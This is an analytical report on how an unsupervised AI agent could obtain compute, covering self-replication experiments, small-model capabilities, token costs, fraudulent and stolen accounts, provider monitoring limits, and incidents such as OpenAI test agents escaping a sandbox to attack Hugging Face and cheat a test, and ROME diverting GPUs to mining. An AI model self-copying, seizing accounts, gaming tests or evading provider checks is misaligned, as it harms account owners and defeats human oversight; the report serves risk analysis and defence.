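With 16 guesses, three accepted tokens and a 50-millisecond delay, the reference model needs about 480 megabits a second for 32 texts but only 15 megabits a second for one. The 20 machines might then write two or three tokens a second instead of one, which is still much slower than the server without GPUs.

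The limit is tighter still for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 93 layers take up nearly 18 GB each. A 16 GB GPU can't hold even one layer and a 40 GB GPU can hold only two, so an agent would need 47 of the larger machines. With a 50-millisecond delay between machines, each token would take more than two seconds. Without spares, all 47 would be running at the same time only 9% of the time.

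## Experiments with models that fit on one or two GPUs

These delays don't affect a model that fits on one machine, so what an agent can do with small machines depends mostly on how capable small models are. Researchers have tested whether models of this size can copy themselves from one machine to another, which is close to what an agent would have to do with each new account.

### Copying a model to a new machine

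Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, told agents to copy a model to a second machine. Each agent had to gain control of the machine, move the model's weights and a scaffold onto it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs on | Success in runs without a refusal | Success once the agent controlled the machine |
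|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its developer's machines | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba. In their names, the number before the first B is the size in billions of parameters, and the number after the A, if there is one, is how many billion parameters are active for each token. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and all the GPUs in the table have 80 GB of memory.

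The researchers deliberately made the second machines easy to take over, giving each a single weakness and none of the defences a real company would have. The agents also got the machines by breaking in, and their success at that doesn't show how well they would do at opening accounts. An agent with an account already controls its machine, so the last column is more relevant here. Air and colleagues describe an earlier test that was closer still to having an account. Its researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the second machine, and it copied itself in 70% of attempts.

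The models often refused, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of its 124 runs. Counting refusals as failures, it succeeded in 7% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%. An agent already acting without permission presumably wouldn't refuse, so the higher success rates, which exclude refusals, are the better guide.

These rates are rough because each model had fewer than 50 runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22–47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10–33% for the larger model, which also used a different scaffold. The larger model was told to start a second agent to do the copying, but in half of the runs where it controlled the machine, the second agent never started. When the second agent did start, the copy worked in 9 of 15 cases, about the same rate as for Qwen3.6-27B (16 of 27).

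Air and colleagues blame most of the later failures on slow file transfers and on agents running out of room for text, "rather than capability limits". That seems generous, because an agent that has to run unattended for weeks needs to handle both problems itself.

Opus 4.6 did far better than any of the small models, but it had no access to its own weights, so it copied Qwen3.5-122B, a much weaker model. If those copies tried the same task, they would succeed about 19% of the time. The chance that Opus 4.6 would succeed and its Qwen copy would then succeed too is about 15% (0.81 × 0.19).

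Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, success fell to 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third, though each step used a different target. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Qwen3.6-27B started on one and spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. This single successful chain shows how quickly the model can spread but isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

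A simple formula shows whether a group of copies would grow:

*new copies per copy = attempts before the account closes × success rate*

The group grows if the result is above one. At one attempt an hour, a 6% success rate gives one new copy every 17 hours on average, and a 57% rate gives one in under two hours. Some fraudulent accounts have lasted for weeks, so an agent that could keep getting accounts would have plenty of time to make copies. It would run short of accounts and money first, because each new copy needs another machine, which adds $1,440 a month in rent at the marketplace price.

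### What fits on one GPU

Qwen3.6-27B takes 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which leaves 26 GB of an 80 GB A100 for the cache and working space. Downloading it takes about 7 minutes at one gigabit per second, compared with 79 minutes for the reference model. Even an account that lasts a few hours would therefore give the agent some useful running time.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour and renting two H100s costs $5 to $8. An A100 can read about 2 TB from memory a second. Because this model uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, it can write at most about 37 tokens a second when generating one text at a time. That is 3.2 million tokens a day, nearly two thirds of what the very active agent writes. Storing the weights at 8 bits would roughly double the speed.

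Gaming cards have less memory. Epoch AI calculates that an RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold a 4-bit model of up to 40 billion parameters if the text is only 8,000 tokens long. Under the same assumptions, a 27-billion-parameter model would leave room for about 18,000 tokens, but Epoch AI notes that some models write 20,000 tokens in a single answer when they reason at length. Models with more compact caches can handle longer texts. Trials at the large clouds mostly exclude GPUs, so an agent would have to look on a marketplace even for a card like this.

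### Harmful campaigns on old hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the policy research organisation RAND, examines how much harm small models could do. It compiles benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and finds that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

If that rate held for the strongest models, a model as good as the reference model would need 100 billion parameters a year later and would fit on one 80 GB GPU at 4 bits. After two years it would need 10 billion and fit on almost any modern graphics card. But 35% was a modest score even then, when the best model on the list scored 52%. The data are also old, since the leaderboard they came from closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

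Puri then estimated the computing needed for four kinds of harmful campaign: political posts from automated accounts, fraudulent emails to a company's staff, phone fraud using a cloned voice, and fake nude images. Puri based the scale of each campaign on past cases, measured the computing needed to generate one piece of text, sound or imagery on a V100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and multiplied by the number of pieces. Puri widened each estimate's range tenfold in both directions to allow for what the estimates left out. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing than the upper estimate for each campaign.

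The amounts of text are small. The largest version of the political campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The very active agent writes that much in two days. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 6 × 10^17 operations to write the posts. One H100 can do that in about 25 minutes if it works on many posts at once.

So the simulation mostly shows that producing the material is cheap. Running a campaign involves much more, and the simulated email fraud assumes that the attacker already has the company email accounts it needs. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, but expects they soon will be.

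Puri also compared the campaigns with five ordinary jobs, including training a system that recommends advertisements, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, and transcribing a day's calls at a small call centre. Puri says each job takes more computing than any of the campaigns. That can't be right for all five, because the paper puts the call-centre job at no more than 10^14 operations, and even the smallest version of the political campaign would take about 10^16.

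The comparison does hold for the largest job, training the recommendation system, which takes 10^18 to 10^19 operations. Puri argues more broadly that a compute limit low enough to stop these campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Cloud providers face the same problem with quotas, because one large GPU is enough to run a small model, and a provider can't set a quota below one GPU without excluding many customers who have ordinary reasons to want one.

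### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming GPU were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It fitted trend lines to the scores of both groups and measured the gap in months. The lag was 6.3 months on a general index, a little over seven months on two exam-style benchmarks, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

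Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate for single GPUs, but later scores suggest that the lag hasn't grown much. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at medium setting on the company's general index. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and GPT-5 scored 85%, according to Epoch AI's data.

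A newer model of the same size did even better in August. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model came within one point of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are roughly 30 and 60 times its size. If these scores reflect the models' real abilities, an agent limited to one GPU loses little by not having a whole server.

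In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, close to the three months that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small model that nearly matches the large open-weight ones would therefore trail the frontier by perhaps half a year.

There are good reasons to think the real lag is longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports many such complaints about Qwen 3.5. Its author suspects that the Artificial Analysis index doesn't represent the frontier very well, and points out that an average can hide a very poor result on one test.

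Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which also measures how well a model avoids making things up, while GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis says that small models can't close this gap by reasoning for longer, because recall depends on the number of parameters.

Long reasoning also takes time. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the index and scored 42. With reasoning off, it generated about a quarter as many and scored 37. An agent on a slow rented GPU might have to switch reasoning off, despite the lower score, to finish tasks in a reasonable time.

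### Long tasks

Most benchmark questions are short, but an unsupervised agent's tasks would often be long, and a small difference in reliability per step can lead to a very large difference in how often a long task is completed. Suppose one model gets 99.5% of steps right and another gets 98%, and neither can recover from a mistake. The better model would complete a 200-step task 37% of the time and the weaker one 2% of the time. In practice, agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so completion rates also depend heavily on how well they do that.

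Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, showed in an isolated test network that an agent using a single-GPU model could keep copying itself for a week without human help. They describe several weaknesses that they had to work around:

- Small models follow instructions less reliably and may try a step before completing the one it depends on.
- They repeat approaches that have already failed.
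- They lose information that they found earlier and need later.
- They write less reliable code and get confused when they have several connections open at once.

Guan and colleagues think that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked knowledge, and that a good scaffold can supply much of it. The low factual scores from Artificial Analysis fit that explanation. But it took a research team to build this scaffold, and an agent would have to bring something similar with it or write its own.

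Even large open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on cybersecurity. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long one it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

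AISI treats the long-task results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a particular skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. The gap was much wider still on Amazon's longest private tasks. A model small enough for one GPU would probably do worse than any of these models.

### Whether small models make the accounts matter more

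The same GPU can run a better model every year. In October 2023, the best model in Epoch AI's data that fitted on one gaming card scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Two and a half years later, Qwen3.5 27B scored 86%. Palisade's test shows a similar change on a task much closer to what an agent would need to do. Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs. Less than a year later, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% while running on a single GPU. An account that provides one GPU therefore becomes more useful to an agent as models improve, even if the provider changes nothing.

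The argument against worrying about this is that defenders improve too. If small models stay 6 to 12 months behind the best models, a cloud provider can always look for false accounts with a stronger model than the agent can use to open them. AISI similarly describes the lag of large open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

Access to a better model doesn't mean that defenders use it well. Puri cites surveys in which companies struggle with AI threats, often because they lack the money or expertise. Air and colleagues note that each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report. Cloud providers should notice sooner, since they can see what each account is using and whether anyone has paid, although Charles Parks ran up large unpaid bills for months.

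The two arguments apply to different parts of the agent's problem. Installing a model on a rented machine doesn't get harder when defenders improve, so once small models can do it reliably, they will remain able to. Opening and keeping accounts requires evading a provider whose defenses can improve, so a lag of several months is a real disadvantage. Small models will therefore probably make each GPU account more valuable to an agent every year, but no easier to get.

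No one knows how well a small model would do in that contest. Palisade's researchers themselves rented the machines for their demonstration, and none of the models in their tests had to open an account, pay for one or get past a provider's fraud checks.

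## Agents that run on a small server and call a hosted model

An agent that calls a hosted model can run on a machine less powerful than most laptops, so it spends most of its money on the text the model reads and writes.

### The server

OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular in early 2026, connects a model to messaging services, files and a web browser, and keeps the agent's notes between sessions. When the model runs elsewhere, OpenClaw needs at least one processor core, 1 GB of memory and about 500 MB of disk, according to Verdent's *OpenClaw System Requirements*. DigitalOcean, which rents out small servers, recommends two processors and 4 GB of memory for personal use. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes variants that other programmers have written for even smaller machines, including PicoClaw and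 ZeroClaw.

A server with two processors and 4 GB of memory rents for roughly $25 a month, or about 80 cents a day. Google's free machine, with 1 GB, just meets OpenClaw's minimum.

The free accounts that PurpleUrchin collected would have been far more useful for running scaffolds that call a hosted model than for running a large model. Each machine had 8 GB of memory, which is plenty for a scaffold. If every service allowed as many hours a month as GitHub did, the 130,000 accounts could have kept about 6,000 scaffolds running for a month.

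### The bill for tokens

A model does not retain earlier requests, so the scaffold resends the record of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record reaches 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on 500 real software problems, which eight models each attempted four times. The average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and the text the models read cost more than the text they wrote.

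Providers make this cheaper by keeping the key-value cache from the previous request and charging much less for text it already covers. The cost of one step is then

*cached text × cache price + new text × input price + reply × output price*

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for technical work that the general public can buy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million of output and $0.20 per million read from the cache. At the cheap end, Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges $0.09, $0.18 and $0.02 for the same three categories on DeepSeek V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters.

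The table assumes that the very active agent takes 5,000 steps a day, or one every 17 seconds, and that the quieter agent takes 500. At each step the model rereads 50,000 cached tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 6.6 cents | 0.14 cents |
| Very active agent, per day | $330 | $6.80 |
| Quieter agent, per day | $33 | $0.68 |
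| $200 allowance, very active agent | 14.5 hours | 29 days |
| $200 allowance, quieter agent | 6 days | 10 months, if the credit doesn't expire first |

The $330 figure is more than four times the $75 that Bollinger and colleagues estimated, because output from Fable 5.2 costs more and because they left out the cost of reading. Calling a model this strong is not much cheaper than renting the eight-GPU reference server, which costs $384 a day on a marketplace, but the agent can buy a few dollars' worth of calls at a time. Without caching, the same work would cost about $2,280 a day.

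V4-Flash cost about the same from its developer, DeepSeek. The very active agent would have spent about $9 a day at the early September prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The quieter agent's tokens cost less than the server.

Spending by Claude Code users suggests that the estimate for the quieter agent is reasonable. Anthropic reports that businesses using this coding agent spend an average of $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 a day for 90% of users. Most of those agents probably stop when the developer does, whereas the quieter agent in the table runs 24 hours a day.

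A badly configured agent can spend this much while idle. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes one OpenClaw user who was paying for 48 automatic checks a day for scheduled tasks, and another whose agent sent more than 100,000 tokens with every message. An agent with both problems would send 4.8 million tokens a day. The standard cache for Claude models lasts five minutes, according to Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code*, so it would expire between the half-hourly checks. At Fable 5.2's full input price, the agent would cost $38 a day.

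Bai and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would also find it hard to budget for tokens. The most expensive run of a task typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Models underestimated their own use, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with the actual numbers. They also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve. Kimi K2, for example, used about 2 million more on those than on problems that every model solved.

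But agents can also economise. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment called CRUX, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten.

### Why the model account is the scarce part

Many companies rent out servers that can run a scaffold, and an agent with a backup of its files could move from one company to another within minutes. Far fewer companies sell access to any particular frontier model. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5.2 directly and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and can withdraw it from all four at once.

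In early September, DeepSeek allowed up to 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash, enough for thousands of agents, so the capacity of a single account isn't the main cause of the scarcity. An agent with one well-funded account could run many copies of itself, but all of them would stop if that account closed.

Small sums also run an agent for much longer this way than they do on rented GPUs. Stripe's average blocked trial was worth about $8, which would run the very active agent on V4-Flash for more than a day. Charles Parks's $3.5 million would run 29 very active agents on Fable 5.2 for a year, or about 1,400 on V4-Flash.

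### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest published case of false accounts at a model provider involves companies, not agents. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

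Anthropic doesn't give the length of an average exchange, so the amount of model use can only be estimated. The next table shows the cost for three possible lengths, at the rates Zivtech lists for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time.

| Assumed exchange | Tokens written | Equivalent days of the very active agent | Cost at list price | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
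| Short question: 500 tokens read, 300 written | 4.8 billion | 960 | $160,000 | $7 |
| Medium request: 2,000 read, 1,000 written | 16 billion | 3,200 | $560,000 | $23 |
| Long agent step: 50,000 cached, 2,000 new, 3,000 written | 48 billion | 9,600 | $1.8 million | $73 |

The middle estimate would supply one very active agent with output for almost nine years, or 107 such agents for a month. But the average account handled only about 670 exchanges, which one such agent would use up in a little over three hours.

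Anthropic writes that Moonshot AI used "hundreds" of accounts. If there were 500, each handled about 6,800 exchanges on average, enough to run an agent for more than a day, though use may have varied widely between accounts.

The accounts may also have been paid for. Anthropic calls them fraudulent because they broke its terms and its ban on customers in China. It mentions shared payment methods but no unpaid bills. The case is strong evidence that well-funded organisations could get thousands of accounts that the provider didn't want them to have, but much weaker evidence that an agent with no money could.

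The companies bought access through resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. An agent could conceivably buy access from a reseller too. It would then need money, but might not need its own account with the developer.

Anthropic eventually traced the campaigns, in some cases to individual researchers, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. It uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a reason to stress the campaigns' scale. The detection methods it describes look for narrow, repetitive requests across many accounts, so we can't infer from its success with them how soon it would notice a single agent doing varied work.

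### Stolen keys

Criminals also use stolen keys or passwords to run hosted models on other people's accounts, which security companies call LLMjacking. The account owner gets the bill. Sysdig described an early case in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. It later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for the most expensive models. Both figures are estimates of what a thief could spend if nobody noticed, not measured losses.

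Few measurements exist. MSSP Alert, a trade news site, reports that one attack left the victim owing $30,000 after three hours. CyberInsider reports more than 85,000 requests to AWS's Bedrock service on 11 July 2024. Both numbers come from Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting this kind of theft.

At current prices, $30,000 would run the very active agent on Fable 5.2 for three months, or on V4-Flash for 12 years. The 85,000 requests equal a day's use by 17 very active agents. So even a short theft could be worth a lot to an agent that could spread out the spending. The thief in the $30,000 case spent $10,000 an hour, which is hard for an account holder to miss.

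As in the distillation campaigns, some of the thieves resold access. Sysdig found more than a dozen servers that passed requests through stolen accounts at OpenAI, AWS, Microsoft Azure and elsewhere.

### The inference chokepoint

Bollinger and colleagues argue for watching hosted models because models increasingly get better results by reasoning for longer on each task, which makes an agent's abilities depend more on how much it can run a model. A cybersecurity director they interviewed put the minimum hardware for a frontier model at eight to sixteen GPUs, rising to 72 or more for some mixture-of-experts models. Only a few companies run the strongest models at scale, so an agent that calls one of these models, instead of stealing weights and renting GPUs, has to do its reasoning on those companies' machines.

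A network operator can see that a machine is contacting a model provider because the requests go to known internet addresses, though their contents are encrypted. The cybersecurity director called monitoring these connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

These agents are hard to detect because so many ordinary programs make the same connections. Suppose 10 million machines contact model providers and ten of them host rogue agents. A monitor that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other machines would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal. A security engineer they interviewed, who had worked on automatic detection of unusual behaviour, told them "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought that trying to tell agents from humans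 by their technical traces would be futile.

The model's provider is in a much better position because it can see the account's payment details and history and, unless the customer has arranged otherwise, the text of each request. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so an investigator who became suspicious within that time could review what the agent had done. The chokepoint is therefore more useful to providers than to independent monitors. Bollinger and colleagues, who wrote their paper for those monitors, recognise this problem and recommend that providers share data with them.

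The argument is also stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones. Any company with a suitable server can host an open-weight model, and the best of these was about three months behind the frontier in Raschka's ranking. An agent that can use a slightly weaker model therefore has many more providers to choose from than the few that offer the strongest one.

### How a provider can stop or change the agent

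Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. An agent that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks, even if the agent had gone undetected.

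Going through an intermediary would not have helped. Vercel, which runs a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had also cut off Fable 5 for all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available through the service.

A provider can also refuse individual requests. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems to screen requests to its Fable models, and deliberately set the screening for Fable 5 to block many harmless requests too. In most of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers the blocked cybersecurity and biology questions. Customers who call Fable from their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models direct teams of other agents, Fable 5 refused some turns and the older Opus 4.8 answered them.

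Sometimes the replacement is permanent. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it retired V4-Flash and began sending requests for the old model to the new one. It also announced that requests for the larger V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. DeepSeek says the new model is better, which may be all that matters to most customers. But an agent's plans depend on the model that reads its notes, and a new model might interpret the notes differently or refuse to continue the plans.

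Open weights give some protection against this. Doubleword still offers the July version of V4-Flash, which DeepSeek has retired. But hosts drop models too. Doubleword stopped accepting requests for the original version on 30 October, according to its *DeepSeek V4-Flash*.

### Switching providers or falling back on a small model

The agent could open accounts with several providers, which is technically easy. OpenClaw works with models from several developers, and DeepSeek accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a scaffold written for one provider needs little change to use another.

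A few spare accounts would also help far more here than they do for a model split across 20 machines, because the agent needs only one working account. If each account lasts ten days on average, replacing one takes a day, and closures are independent, an agent with one account loses access after ten days on average. With two accounts, it takes about 65 days on average before both are closed at the same time, and with three, it takes about 15 months before all are.

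Closures probably wouldn't be independent, though. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers, and similar sharing about a rogue agent could lead providers to close several accounts in the same week. Each account also needs its own means of payment and whatever proof of identity the provider requires. Once the last account is closed, the agent has no model it can use to plan how to open another.

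A small model on a rented GPU would avoid that last problem but would perform worse on long tasks. One 80 GB GPU costs $48 a day at the marketplace price, seven times what the very active agent spends on V4-Flash. The scaffold's own server has 4 GB of memory, far too little for a 27-billion-parameter model. While it still had a working account, the agent would have to either rent the GPU and keep paying for it as a backup, or set up ordinary software to rent one when the last account closed.

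## What agents have taken in recorded incidents

Agents have used accounts and machines without permission. In most of the known cases, a person had opened the account, and the agent got in with a key that someone had given it or left exposed. Nobody involved has reported that an agent used the compute to run a model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI reports that some got out through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent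 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) announced later that month that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services, using passwords or keys that people had left in public view. The agents relayed traffic and staged files through one account and stored data in another. They only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI also found "a few accounts" that agents had entered during other tests.

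The relay was probably an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal says the customer designed it to run code from anyone on the internet and did not require a login. Agents first ran code there on the morning of 9 July and were still using it late on 12 July, about 86 hours later. Neither OpenAI nor Modal has published the size of the machine. A small server of the kind that runs a scaffold would cost about $3 to rent for 86 hours.

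The storage account seems to have belonged to a user of a software package service that OpenAI doesn't name. The agents used it from 9 to 13 July to store credentials, attack tools and data from Hugging Face. The largest file size OpenAI gives for any part of the incident is 731 MB. The 4-bit files of an existing trillion-parameter model total about 800 times that size.

The agents also got computing power from Hugging Face itself. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 workers, isolated programs that process data sets on the company's servers, and gained administrator-level control of a cluster, a group of servers managed together. They used this access to collect more credentials and data.

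Some of those credentials were for Hugging Face's cloud accounts. Such credentials can let their holder start machines at the owner's expense, but OpenAI doesn't mention the agents starting any GPU machines this way. Sysdig describes an attacker, apparently a person working with AI tools, who took over a company's AWS account, called hosted models through it and started GPU machines to train a model.

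The agents at Hugging Face seem to have been more careful with cloud commands. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation. Carreira found that every destructive cloud command the agent issued was a dry run, which simulates a command without running it.

### Where the models were running

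The evidence suggests that OpenAI's models stayed on its own machines, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright. Every agent was part of a test OpenAI had started. METR found that the attack wound down after many of those test runs ended on 12 July, which is hard to explain if the agents had copies running elsewhere. OpenAI later stopped the main model by shutting down jobs on its own systems and locking away the weights, and its technical report doesn't mention any weights leaving the company.

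The agents therefore used the outside machines as tools, while their reasoning, which needed far more compute, ran on OpenAI's GPUs. As a rough estimate, if all 700 attacking agents were as busy as the very active agent in the earlier estimates, their model use would cost about $231,000 a day at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. Paying for it with AWS's $200 credits would take 1,155 new accounts every day. At twenty agents per server, the 700 agents would need about 35 servers with eight H200 GPUs each.

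The true figure could be quite different. Not all the agents were active for the whole day, but OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. METR estimates that its investigation alone used $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

The agents had a huge amount of free computing because a laboratory paid for their reasoning, and perhaps a few dollars' worth of server time from outside accounts. Those accounts were valuable because of what the agents could reach from them. Without a laboratory paying for its reasoning, an agent could have taken over the same accounts and still had no model to run.

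### The accounts that OpenAI's agents created

OpenAI reports that the agents created new accounts inside the company, but it reports no new accounts at outside companies. From late June, the agents gave themselves administrator accounts on the internal package server, and OpenAI's staff removed 22 of these on 20 July. The agents needed control of the server to create them, but no payment card or proof of identity.

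An earlier episode came closer to using a free hosting offer. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found exposed keys to six Hugging Face accounts. They used two of the accounts to host small web applications that passed requests to other websites. One agent was using the first application for a Google search within five minutes.

Hugging Face has usually given such applications two processor cores and 16 GB of memory for free. If these applications got the same, each had four times the memory DigitalOcean recommends for running OpenClaw, so an agent could have run a scaffold on one.

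Access can also outlast the agent that obtained it. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a group of servers in OpenAI's own cloud.

None of the 1,200 agents is known to have opened an outside account, though they had days to try. This doesn't show that they couldn't, because they had little reason to. Other people's keys were publicly available, and OpenAI was already supplying the GPUs.

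Their task didn't require more compute either. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Neither aim requires a rented GPU, so the incident is poor evidence about what an agent would do if its task needed one.

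### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME, an Alibaba model that works as an agent, did use GPUs for something its developers hadn't approved. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning over several training runs, so they compared the alert times with their own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted some of the GPUs to cryptocurrency mining and had separately opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, neither of which it had been instructed to do.

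The paper's account of the incident mentions no purchases, wallets or new accounts, though some retellings add that ROME bought things or set up wallets. The GPUs belonged to the training set-up, where the agent was already running.

The account also leaves out how many GPUs the agent diverted, for how long, what it earned, and who would have received the coins. The recipient matters because the agent could in principle have spent the coins on machines elsewhere if it controlled the receiving address, but would have gained nothing if it had copied the address from an example in its training data.

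The earnings were probably tiny in either case. A day on the reference server costs $1,536 at the large-cloud price, and mining for that day at PurpleUrchin's rate of return would earn roughly $2. That would buy one GPU-hour on a marketplace, while the server provides 192 GPU-hours in a day. PurpleUrchin mined on ordinary processors, so the rate of return on GPUs could be several times better, but an agent that wanted computing would still get far more by using the server directly.

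The ROME incident is good evidence that an agent can start using resources for an unapproved purpose without anyone suggesting it. It is much weaker evidence that agents can acquire resources, because ROME already had access to the GPUs.

### Bills on a user's own account

An ordinary user's cloud account can supply far more compute than a trial account. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that used its operator's AWS account to start servers for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering.

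The operator stopped the agent after roughly a day and reported a bill of $6,531.30, according to a summary by Kelly. The operator also asked the network's members for donations. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. The operator said the agent had repeatedly deployed the same set of machines, so most of the money presumably went on duplicates. Kelly notes that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements.

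The original bill equals about 33 full AWS free-plan credits, and at $8 per GPU-hour it would pay for 102 hours on the reference server. If the charges built up over 24 hours, the agent was spending $272 an hour, enough to rent four such servers at once. Nobody has suggested that the agent was trying to gather compute for itself.

AWS might not have let the agent rent GPUs. Scanning a network doesn't need them, so the account's GPU quota may have been zero.

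InfoQ (2026) attributes the bill to a single credential that had no spending limit and let the agent start machines without restriction. It recommends giving each agent a separate account with rules that block expensive types of machine. Such rules would stop careless and scheming agents equally well, provided they were in place before the agent got the credential.

Using hosted models can also lead to unexpected bills. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* reports that an AWS user received a $30,000 invoice for using Claude, with no warning when the account's credits ran out. The incident involved confusing billing rather than a rogue agent, but the account's owner learned of the charges only from the invoice.

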